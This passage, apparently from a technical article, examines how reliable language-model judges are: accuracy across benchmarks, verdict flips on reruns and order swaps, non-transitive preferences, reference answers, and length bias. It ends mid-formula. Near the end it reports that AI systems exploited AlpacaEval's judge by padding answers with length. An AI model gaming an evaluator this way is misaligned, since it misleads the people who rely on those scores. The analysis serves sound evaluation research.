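By spring 2026 the best judges picked the correct answer for nearly all JudgeBench pairs. The table shows how often seven of the 21 judges in Norman and colleagues' study matched the labels on each of its three benchmarks.

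| Judge | MT-Bench (human preference) | JudgeBench (correctness) | RewardBench (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 96% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 81% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 67% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 66% | 89% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81% | 65% | 83% |

MT-Bench hardly distinguishes these 21 judges. Their kappa varied by 13.5 points on MT-Bench and by 60.4 points on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked seventeenth on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. A team that picked its judge by MT-Bench score would choose Llama over GPT-5.4, although Llama picks the wrong answer on a third of the JudgeBench pairs and GPT-5.4 on a fifth.

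If the judge has to tell right answers from wrong ones, a team should choose it by its score on a correctness benchmark and ignore small differences on MT-Bench. If only tone or helpfulness matters, price is a reasonable way to choose, because most of these judges do about equally well on MT-Bench.

RewardBench falls between the two, with a kappa spread of 28 points. Its pairs cover chat, safety and reasoning, and many are now easy. Tan and colleagues noted in 2024 that the best models already reached 97% on its mathematics and code pairs, probably because developers had trained on some of the same data. RewardBench's standard loading code puts the better answer first in every pair, so a judge that always picked the first answer would get a perfect score. Norman and colleagues randomized the order.

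The 96% scores on JudgeBench may be a few points too high. With two possible labels, 96% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.93, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 0.84. The most likely reason for the gap is that the percentages leave out pairs on which the judge named no winner. If those pairs count as errors, the scores fall to roughly 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 94% for Claude Opus 4.6, still far ahead of GPT-4o.

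GPT-5.4 would probably score well above 81% with reasoning, which Norman and colleagues had switched off, while Gemini 3.1 Pro could still use up to 128 reasoning tokens. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model scored 84% on JudgeBench when allowed to reason, matching the much larger GPT-5.6 without reasoning. The small model took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for a model of the same size that gives its verdict directly. Larger models seem to gain less from reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared three small models with and without reasoning and found that the larger ones had less room to improve because they were already more accurate without it.

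A more serious limitation is that all the wrong answers in JudgeBench came from GPT-4o. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score as a judge fell from 64% to 45%, and GPT-4o's fell from 57% to 54%. A 2026 model's mistakes are presumably harder to spot than a 2024 model's, so a judge that scores 96% on JudgeBench could do much worse on answers from models of its own generation. The pairs have also been public since 2024, and some may have ended up in training data.

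### Ranking models without an answer key

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 often disagreed with humans on single items, but its ranking of models closely matched theirs. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested whether pairwise verdicts can also reproduce a ranking by accuracy when the judge has no access to the correct answers. They used five benchmarks with known answers and removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers. They then showed a judge two models' answers to the same question and asked which one it was more confident was correct. They used a Bradley-Terry fit to turn these verdicts into a ranking of 10 to 27 models per benchmark, then compared it with the ranking by accuracy.

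Their main measure is Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated ones about 0. A tau of 0.8 means that one pair of models in ten is in the wrong order. The table shows the results for three of the five judges.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b | o3 | phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
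| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

In Remeli and Hardt's paper, the main judge, a small open model from OpenAI called gpt-oss-20b, had an average tau of 0.79 across five benchmarks. Their conference slides give a tau above 0.79 for all five, but in the paper the judge scored 0.82 or higher on four and only 0.56 on SimpleQA, where it ranked more than a fifth of the model pairs in the wrong order. It could answer only 4.9% of the SimpleQA questions itself. The much stronger o3 answered 59% and reached a tau of 0.82, while Microsoft's phi-4 answered 4.5% and produced a nearly useless ranking.

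Weak judges often did worse when they graded each answer on its own, the usual alternative to pairwise comparison. When Remeli and Hardt asked gpt-oss-20b whether each SimpleQA answer was correct, tau fell to 0.24. For phi-4 it fell to −0.48, partly because phi-4 marked most "I don't know" replies as incorrect and so penalized models that admitted uncertainty. One of the four weak judges, Google's gemma-3-27b-it, did better with this method, apparently by luck. The strong judge also did better, with a tau of 0.96. Pairwise comparison therefore looks safer when the judge's quality is unknown, but grading answers individually works well if the judge knows the correct answers.

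These results are evidence that pairwise judging does not mainly reward style. In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to decide on something other than correctness. If it had used features unrelated to ability, a ranking from these comparisons alone would not have reflected ability, but that ranking had a tau of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all comparisons. Correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own model family also changed the rankings only slightly.

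Part of the explanation is a fault that Remeli and Hardt call echo, in which a model fails to stop after its final answer and repeats itself. In their test on BIG-Bench Hard, echo affected 98% of the answers from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and none of GPT-4o's. To test whether echo influences verdicts, they added repeated text to one of two clean answers. When both answers were right or both were wrong, o3's preference for the first answer fell from 65% to 29% if the first had the echo, and rose to 81% if the second did. When only one answer was correct, they found no clear effect, but with 108 pairs per condition they couldn't rule out a moderate one.

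Judges respond to appearance, but here the better-looking answers mostly came from the more accurate models. Appearance is no longer a guide to accuracy when someone makes a bad answer look better, as Tripathi and colleagues did. Remeli and Hardt did not test models optimized to win comparisons, or questions without a known answer. Their models also ranged from very weak to very strong, and no two on a benchmark were within one percentage point in accuracy. Ranking ten nearly equal frontier models would be harder. Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show whether the top model's answers are good, because one model ranks first even if all of them fail.

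### Questions the judge can't answer

On JudgeBench, models were only slightly better at judging answers than at solving the problems themselves, even though checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Tan and colleagues had four models solve the underlying problems, and three scored about as well at solving as at judging. GPT-4o, for example, solved 55% and judged 57% correctly. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro was clearly better at judging. The results also differed by subject. GPT-4o was better at judging in mathematics, where it judged 75% of pairs correctly and solved 59% of the problems, but worse in programming, where it judged 60% correctly and solved 74%. This may be because a wrong step in a calculation is visible on the page, while a bug may only show up when the program runs.

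*SciEx* (2024), a benchmark of university computer science exams, reports more encouraging results. Models that were far from solving the exams still graded them much as experts did, and the grades from the open model Llama 3 had a correlation of 0.88 with expert grades. But this figure is for whole exams, where errors on individual questions can cancel out. Adding reference answers to the prompt generally improved the grading.

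A reference answer can greatly improve a judge's accuracy when a question has only one correct answer. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on questions about perovskite solar cells. With the answer key, Qwen3-14B, a small open model, marked 88% of answers correctly. Without it, the figure fell to 55%, and the judge accepted 46% of the wrong answers. Based on those marks, the tested models' accuracy would have been 48%, but the judge's error rates imply that it was about 20%. With relevant passages from the scientific literature instead of the key, the judge still marked only 68% of answers correctly. Frontier judges did better than Qwen3-14B without the key, but even with the passages they rejected a third of the correct answers.

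A reference answer can also partly replace reasoning. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, the fast 4-billion-parameter judge was far behind the reasoning judge when it had no reference answer. When given one, it scored 4 points higher than the reasoning judge on JudgeBench, a difference that could be due to chance.

Giving a judge a reference answer can make it less accurate when many different answers are acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct items and on incorrect ones, so that guessing scores 0.5. On factual questions with a single answer, the reference raised balanced accuracy from 0.65 to 0.92, though some of this gain is trivial, since a correct answer often just repeats the reference. But when the judge had to find errors in summaries and got a human-written summary in place of the article, it scored 0.55, slightly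 below the 0.57 it scored without either text. It flagged correct sentences as errors because the human summary didn't contain them. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found a similar problem with short answers, where judges that saw only the references gave low scores to correct answers that the references omitted. Averaging several judges doesn't fix this, because they all make the same mistake.

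Judges most need reference answers for new problems at the limit of what the best models can do, but these are also the hardest problems to get references for. A judge can write its own reference, as GPT-4 did in 2023, but on these problems its solution may be wrong too. Alternatively, experts can label a small sample, which is then used to correct the judge's results on the rest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

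## Whether a judge repeats its own verdict

If a judge gives two contradictory verdicts on the same pair of answers, at least one is wrong, and this can be detected without human labels or an answer key. The four common tests are to send the judge the same prompt again, swap the order of the two answers, change the wording or the grading scale, and check whether the verdicts on several answers fit into one ranking. Recent judges usually pass the first test, but many do much worse when the order changes.

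### Sending the same prompt again

A language model usually draws its next token at random, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how random the draw is. If the model gives token i the raw score z_i, it picks that token at temperature T with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at temperature 1 a judge has an 80% chance of naming the first answer and a 20% chance of naming the second. At temperature 0.5, the first answer's chance rises to 94%. At temperature 0, which means always taking the most likely token, it is 100%. If the judge writes an explanation before its verdict, sampling begins with the explanation, and a different opening sentence can lead to a different winner.

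Even at temperature 0, a judge doesn't always give the same reply. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is computed as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is computed as 0.1. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the varying replies to the changing load on the server. A server handles requests from many users in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the sums. The post rejects the common view that the main cause is parallel calculations finishing in an unpredictable order. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one is chosen, and everything the judge writes afterwards may then change too.

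*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how often this variation changes the verdict. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged 29 pairs of closely matched answers 50 times each at temperature 1. The *repeat flip rate*, the share of verdicts that differ from the judge's own majority verdict, averaged 13.6% but varied widely between questions. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on 28% of the questions, but the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and each gave the same verdict all 50 times on at least eight questions.

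Yagubyan concludes that about one in seven verdicts would change on a second run. This is slightly too low, because either run can depart from the majority verdict. The flip rates for the individual questions imply that two runs disagree about 18% of the time.

A bigger problem with reading these numbers as pure randomness is that Yagubyan randomized the order of the answers from trial to trial. The trials therefore weren't identical, and some of the flips are probably position effects. Under this design, a perfectly repeatable judge that always picked the first answer would still choose each answer about half the time, for a flip rate near 50%. GPT-4o-mini had flip rates of 44% to 46% on four questions, which fits this pattern.

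The results at temperature 0 suggest the same thing. The average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the rate for one question stayed at 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers, but the changing order seems a more likely cause for the question at 50%.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each on MT-Bench conversations. The most stable, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. In the other cases, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagreed, so on average two runs disagreed at least about 26% of the time. Yagubyan found less disagreement, even with answers chosen to be hard to separate.

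Newer judges at temperature 0 are much steadier. Norman and colleagues repeated comparisons with 17 of their judges, and the repeat flip rate averaged 3.1% on MT-Bench and 5.0% on JudgeBench. No judge exceeded 6% on MT-Bench. These rates are slightly too low because, with only three to five runs per item, each verdict helps decide the majority it is compared with. However, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a roughly 40-fold spread in stability between judges with their settings held fixed, and the highest flip rates on nearly tied pairs.

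### How much repeated voting helps

The obvious remedy for random variation is to ask several times and take the majority verdict. If each vote independently matches the judge's usual verdict with probability p, the majority of three votes matches it with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If each vote independently has a probability of 0.86 of matching the judge's usual verdict, the majority of three votes matches it with probability 0.636 + 0.311 = 0.947. The first term is the chance that all three match, and the second is the chance that exactly two do. With eleven votes, at least six have to match. The gain from adding votes depends heavily on how likely a single vote is to match.

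| Reliability of one vote | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.95 | over 0.99 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

A single vote in Yagubyan's data matched the 50-trial verdict 86.6% of the time. Taking the majority of three votes raised this only to about 90%, and it took eleven votes to reach 95%. Three votes would have been enough for 95% if the judge were equally consistent on every question, but its consistency varies widely. As a hypothetical example, if the judge always gives the same verdict on half of the questions and gives its usual verdict 72% of the time on the other half, a single vote matches 86% of the time on average. With three votes, the first half stays at 100% and the second rises to 81%, so the average is only 90%.

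Extra votes are therefore worth collecting only where the judge's verdict varies. For the 15 least stable questions, Yagubyan needed 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 votes weren't enough for 95%. Yagubyan suggests 5 to 10 votes as a first screen and 20 to 50 for the pairs that remain unclear. If the votes still split 26 to 24 after that, calling the pair a tie seems more sensible than looking for the true winner.

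Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments only reveals the verdict the judge usually gives. If the judge prefers the wrong answer 70% of the time, the majority of eleven votes will be wrong about 92% of the time.

Setting the temperature to 0 takes less compute than voting, but it fixes a single reply instead of averaging over several. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared the two by having a judge spot factual errors in summaries. The majority of three sampled runs beat one run without sampling by 1.4 to 3.0 points of balanced accuracy. Nearly all of this gain came from voting, although they conclude that switching off sampling hurts performance. A single sampled run was less than one point better than a run without sampling.

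Repeat flips affect a leaderboard less than they affect individual verdicts, because they go in both directions and partly cancel out. With Yagubyan's flip rates, rerunning a 100-question benchmark would typically move a win rate by about 3 points, while drawing 100 different questions would move it by about 5. *Pinned and Still Unstable* also finds that the noise between neighboring models on a leaderboard comes mainly from the choice of prompts. A team with a fixed budget should usually spend it on more questions if it needs a ranking, and on more votes if it has to act on an individual verdict.

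### Swapping the order

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues ran a deliberately hard test of position bias. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 first-turn MT-Bench questions twice, producing pairs of very similar answers. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. When a judge's verdicts differed, it usually favored the answer shown first.

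Claude-v1 apparently favored the label "Assistant A" as well as the first position. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the prompt, its consistency rose to 56% and it began to favor the second answer.

Position mattered much less when the answers were easy to tell apart. GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of the comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Consistency was also higher for mathematics and coding questions (86%) than for writing (42%) or the humanities (36%). On the near-identical pairs, adding three worked examples of good judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive. Zheng and colleagues didn't use the examples by default, partly because higher consistency might not mean higher accuracy.

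By 2026 the best judges had almost lost this bias, but others had not. The table shows results from Norman and colleagues at temperature 0. The *order flip rate* is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order is swapped.

| Judge | Repeat flips, MT-Bench | Order flips, MT-Bench | Order flips, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.1% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
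| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 5.7% | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.8% | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.6% | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5% | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.5% | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Average of 17 judges | 3.1% | 9.9% | 17.3% |

The average order flip rate rises from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench, but the two strongest judges flip less often on JudgeBench. A plausible explanation is that judges choose by position when they can't tell the answers apart. The answers in an MT-Bench pair may not really differ, whereas in JudgeBench one is always right and the other wrong. A judge that can solve the JudgeBench problems therefore has a clear basis for choosing, while a weaker judge still chooses by position.

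Some order flips are random, because the judge sees each order in a separate call. At MiniMax M2.7's repeat flip rate of 5.7%, two identical calls would disagree about 11% of the time, so randomness could explain more than half of its order flips. For Qwen 3 8B, the same calculation gives 1%, so nearly all of its order flips come from the order itself.

Norman and colleagues also report a position-bias index for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, ranging from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. They define it as the distance between 50% and the first position's share of verdicts over both orders. By that definition, one position would have won 69% of Qwen 3 8B's verdicts, which is hard to reconcile with its order flip rate of 18.9%. When a judge picks the same answer in both orders, each position gets one win, so only flipped pairs can favor a position. Even if every flipped pair favored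 the same position, that position would win only 59% of verdicts. The published index may be the gap between the two positions' shares, which is twice the distance from 50%, or ties may have affected it.

A judge can also have a low index and still flip often, if some of its flips favor the first position and others the second. MiniMax M2.7 has an index of only 0.020 but flips almost as often as Qwen 3 8B. The order flip rate is therefore more useful for anyone who relies on individual verdicts.

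How often a judge changes its verdict when the two texts are swapped depends on the task as much as on the judge. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to choose between two summaries, with no ties allowed. GPT-OSS-120b changed its verdict on 24% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 53%. Norman and colleagues measured a rate of only 5% for GPT-OSS-120b on MT-Bench. On the chatbot answers with advertising in *LLMAdBench*, eight judges averaged 31%, and the best judge still changed 24% of its verdicts.

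Flips are also more common when one model wrote all the answers, as in training and best-of-n selection. Feng and colleagues tested 13 judges on an easy set of pairs, where the answers came from different models, and a hard set, where they all came from one. The most consistent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, contradicted itself on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones. GPT-5-Chat did so on 14% and 44%. The judges ran at their default temperatures, so these figures include some random variation.

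Judges also differ in which position they favor. The judges of 2023 mostly leaned toward the first answer. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which tested judges on summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second answer in both orders on 794 pairs and the first answer in both orders on one. GPT-4o-mini also leaned toward the second, by 273 pairs to 27, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was closer to neutral, at 68 to 38. A correction that assumes a first-position bias would make Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini worse.

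### Why repeatability isn't validity

A judge that always picks the first answer would give the same verdict every time the prompt is repeated, so its repeat flip rate would be 0%. If the order of the answers were swapped, it would always pick the other answer, so its order flip rate would be 100%. If the correct answer came first in half of the pairs, this judge would be right half of the time, which is no better than chance, yet it would get a perfect score on a test that only repeats the prompt.

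Of the 17 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable on MT-Bench, but it also had the largest position bias and one of the lowest scores on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the second most repeatable and had the second largest bias. A strong preference for one position makes verdicts easier to repeat because they depend less on comparing two similar answers, so these results are not contradictory, although Norman and colleagues call them a "consistency–bias paradox".

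### What order swaps repair and what they hide

Swapping the order of the answers corrects average win rates very well. Suppose a judge can tell the answers of models X and Y apart on 60 of 100 questions, and prefers X on 40 of them and Y on 20. On the other 40 questions it picks whichever answer comes first. If X always comes first, X wins 80% of the comparisons. If X always comes second, it wins only 40% and appears to be the worse model. If the judge sees each pair in both orders and conflicting verdicts count as ties, X has 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties, which is a win rate of 60% when a tie counts as half a win. Judging each question once in random order also gives 60% on average.

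Some studies still use a fixed order, which is riskier. *Pinned and Still Unstable* always put the reference answer first in its main comparisons, and acknowledges that a position preference could have shifted the win rates. If every model is compared with the same reference in the same position, the ranking of the models may still be correct, but a win rate above 50% no longer shows that a model beat the reference.

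*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that when one answer in a pair is correct and the judge changes its pick after the answers are swapped, it is right in one order and wrong in the other. Its accuracy on such pairs therefore averages 50% across the two orders. Calling the pair a tie usefully marks the verdict as uninformative, but it doesn't show which answer is correct.

A results table therefore shouldn't combine all ties into one count. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* separately counts ties in both orders, ties in only one order, and complete reversals. Only a tie in both orders is evidence that the judge has no preference between the answers.

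Researchers disagree about how serious the flips are. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that they occur mostly on close pairs, where a well-calibrated judge will often flip. This is reasonable when the judge can't declare a tie, because any choice between two equally good answers is arbitrary. The argument is weaker on JudgeBench, where one of the answers is wrong. It also doesn't explain why a judge would pick the second answer in 794 uncertain cases and the first in only one. Random guesses would roughly cancel out, but a bias like this favors whichever model's answer is shown second.

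### Changing the wording or the scale

Two prompts that ask for the same thing can produce different winners. Yagubyan tried a second template on ten questions, with 20 trials per judge, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The sample is small, and some of those majorities were probably narrow enough to change by chance. The second template also told the judge to think step by step, so it was more than a rewording.

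No prompt wording works best for every judge. When Zheng and colleagues asked for two scores instead of a winner, GPT-3.5's consistency when the answers were swapped rose from 46% to 55%, while GPT-4's fell from 65% to 51%. A shorter prompt without the warning against position bias lowered GPT-4's consistency only to 62.5%, or two questions out of 80, so telling a judge to ignore the order seems to achieve very little.

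Feng and colleagues found that changing the prompt barely affected the overall consistency of one small judge, Qwen3-4B. This is compatible with Yagubyan's result, because a judge can contradict itself equally often under two prompts and still pick different winners. A team that changes its prompt template should rerun the old comparisons with the new template before comparing results.

A judge's verdict can also change with the grading scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models score 5,497 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. They converted the scores to a common range and calculated an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when each item gets the same score on every scale and near 0 when scores for the same item vary as much as scores for different items. The average was 0.96 for moral choices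 and 0.95 for toxicity, but only 0.74 on MT-Bench, where the small model Mistral 7B had a correlation of 0.48. The judges ran at temperature 1, so some of this variation would probably have appeared even if the scale had stayed the same.

Li, Zhao and colleagues recommend the 0–5 scale because it matched 12 human raters most closely on a sample of 150 items, with a correlation of 0.85. The 0–100 scale reached 0.84 and the 0–10 scale 0.81. These differences are small, and the 0–10 scale did best on the 25 items from MT-Bench. The results give stronger reason to avoid comparing scores from different scales than to prefer any particular scale.

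A judge's scores can also conflict with its own pairwise verdicts. In tests by Feng and colleagues, GPT-5-Chat's scores and comparisons agreed on 78% of pairs of answers from models of different ability, but on only 42% of pairs from a single model. Rounding probably explains some of these conflicts. If a judge would rate two answers 8.6 and 9.1 but gives only whole numbers, both get a 9, yet it can reasonably prefer the second in a direct comparison. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts this as an inconsistency.

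Single scores are also noisy. Yagubyan estimates a margin of error of about ±1.2 points on a 10-point scale, while the two answers to a question differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points on average. If one answer scores 8 and the other scores 9 in a single grading, that is therefore weak evidence that the second is better.

### Verdicts that go in a circle

If a judge picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C. This property is called *transitivity*, and any ranking depends on it. Separate pairwise verdicts can violate it, but fixed scores can't, because numbers always have an order.

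A violation can occur without randomness or position bias. *TAME* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve themselves in steps, gives an example with three options and three categories. In the version here, the options are answers and the category names are invented.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Answer B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Answer C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

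Suppose the judge compares answers on accuracy, clarity and detail, and prefers whichever is better on at least two of them. B beats A on clarity and detail, C beats B on accuracy and detail, and A beats C on accuracy and clarity. Each verdict is defensible, but together they form a cycle, and all three answers have the same average score of 0.6. A system that replaced its current answer whenever the judge preferred a new one would go from A to B to C and back to A forever.

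Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often a judge's preferences are non-transitive on the AlpacaEval instructions. They picked groups of three models and had a judge compare all three pairs of answers to each instruction, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in ability and on 8.5% when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the rate was 21% to 23% for every group.

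A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of three verdicts are cycles. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was almost as high. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, the rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, all well below chance.

Position bias causes some of the cycles. Xu and colleagues found far more cycles on instructions where swapping the order changed at least one verdict. For GPT-4 Turbo, judging both orders and averaging the results produced 17% to 44% fewer non-transitive cases than a single call in random order. Some cycles remained even where the order made no difference, perhaps because the judge applied different criteria to different pairs, as in the example from *TAME*. Letting the judge reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles,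 and letting it declare ties made both problems worse.

Counts of violations can make judges look more illogical than they are. Some studies, including *TrustJudge*, also count cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie. *Pair Difficulty Matters* cites a finding that ties account for 85% to 90% of all violations. This pattern can be reasonable. If three answers deserve scores of 7.0, 7.3 and 7.6 and the judge can only notice differences of at least half a point, it will call both neighboring pairs ties and still prefer the third answer to the first.

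Feng and colleagues had each judge compare six answers in pairs. Judging all 15 pairs in both orders gives 30 verdicts, and they counted the fewest that would have to change for all 30 to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. When the six answers came from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts needed 4.1 changes on average and Llama 3.1 8B's needed 8.9.

The number of changes is presented as a measure of global logical coherence, but most of it is order flips counted again. Every flipped pair needs at least one change because its two verdicts contradict each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped on 25% of the 15 pairs, which accounts for 3.75 of its 4.1 changes, and Llama's flips account for 8.6 of its 8.9. Cycles therefore explain few of the changes, although the flips may have hidden some cycles.

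In the same study, Feng and colleagues tried to keep the judge's criteria from shifting by having it write one grading rubric per question and use it for every pair of answers. Order flips fell by 16% and the number of necessary changes by 11%. These gains are modest, but the method requires only one extra call per question.

### Rankings without a fixed reference

Cycles matter most on leaderboards that compare every model with a single reference. Suppose that across a benchmark, model A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. The table shows the win rates with each model as the reference.

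| Reference | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 60% | C |
| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | A |
| C | 40% | 60% | 50% | B |

The verdicts are the same in every row, but each model ranks first in one row. The choice of reference therefore determines the winner, and adding more questions wouldn't change that.

Xu and colleagues found no cycle like this in the overall results of 20 models when GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair in both orders. Cycles on single instructions were too rare and too mixed to produce one overall. But the size of a model's lead depended on its opponent, enough to change the ranking. For example, GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by 68% to 67% when Llama-3-70B was the reference, but trailed it by 68% to 72% when Claude 3 Opus was. In a direct comparison, the two tied at 50%.

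They then ranked all 20 models 20 times, using each model as the reference once. Only 20% of the models had the same rank every time. That figure exaggerates the instability, because two nearly equal models that trade places both count as having moved, and a one-point lead like GPT-4o's could easily be chance. Still, a model's exact rank on a leaderboard with one reference shouldn't be given much weight.

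One remedy is a *round-robin*, in which every model is compared with every other and a Bradley-Terry fit combines the results. This averages each model's results over many opponents, so no single reference model decides the order, though the cycles remain. With Chatbot Arena as the standard and a correction for answer length, the usual AlpacaEval method misordered about 17 of the 190 pairs of models, and the round-robin misordered about 13. The length correction had a much larger effect, since AlpacaEval misordered about 35 pairs without it.

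In a full round-robin, adding one model to a leaderboard of 100 takes 100 new pairings instead of one. Xu and colleagues propose a tournament that works like a binary search. It pairs the new model with an opponent, estimates the new model's strength with a Bradley-Terry fit, and then picks a next opponent of similar estimated strength. This takes about seven pairings, and in their tests the rankings were almost as good as those from the full round-robin. A team that only wants to compare a new version of its product with the old one can skip the tournament and judge the pair directly in both orders, since a cycle needs at least three competitors.

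## Preference for long and well-formatted answers

The order in which a judge sees two answers doesn't affect their quality, so a verdict that depends on order is an error. A preference for longer answers is harder to assess, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. Here, a *bias* is a change in a judge's verdict caused by a feature that doesn't change the answer's quality. To show a bias, an experiment has to vary only that feature.

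*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers that one model wrote to the same creative prompt. GPT-4 generally preferred the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in word count was large. But the paper notes that the longer answers may have been better, so this correlation doesn't establish that GPT-4 prefers length itself.

Varying length alone is difficult. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared texts written to different quality levels, and the better text was longer in 99.3% of comparisons. In a follow-up with the length advantage reversed, preference for the better text fell from 64.2% to 45.0%. This suggests that people have a strong length bias, but the drop could be anywhere from 4 to 34 points. The lengthened texts were also newly generated, so they may have contained more useful analysis.

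### Padding without new content

In an early test, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original. A five-item list thus became a ten-item list that made every point twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%, or 2 of 23. Repetition makes an answer slightly worse, if anything, so these preferences show a bias. With only 23 answers, GPT-4's true rate could be well above 9%, and it might have preferred the padded version more often if the padding had been less obvious than a repeated list.

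People also tend to prefer longer answers when judging ordinary text. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, when two answers differed in length by more than 30 characters, GPT-4 with AlpacaEval's prompt chose the longer one 68% of the time, and people did so 64% of the time. Changing the prompt made a bigger difference than this gap, as GPT-4's rate ranged from 60% to 74% with other prompts. Llama 3 70B, a cheaper alternative, chose the longer answer 79% of the time.

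People therefore share part of the preference for length, but it can still do harm. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people and language models rate deliberately flawed answers, and answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. A judge that copies human preferences will also copy this preference.

AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length because people had a similar preference for longer answers. According to Dubois and colleagues, the leaderboard then showed that AI systems could exploit the judge's preference in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

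### Length-controlled win rates

The correction by Dubois and colleagues asks what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference model's. It uses a logistic regression, which adds up several influences and converts the total z into a probability with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For model m, reference model b and instruction x, the formula is

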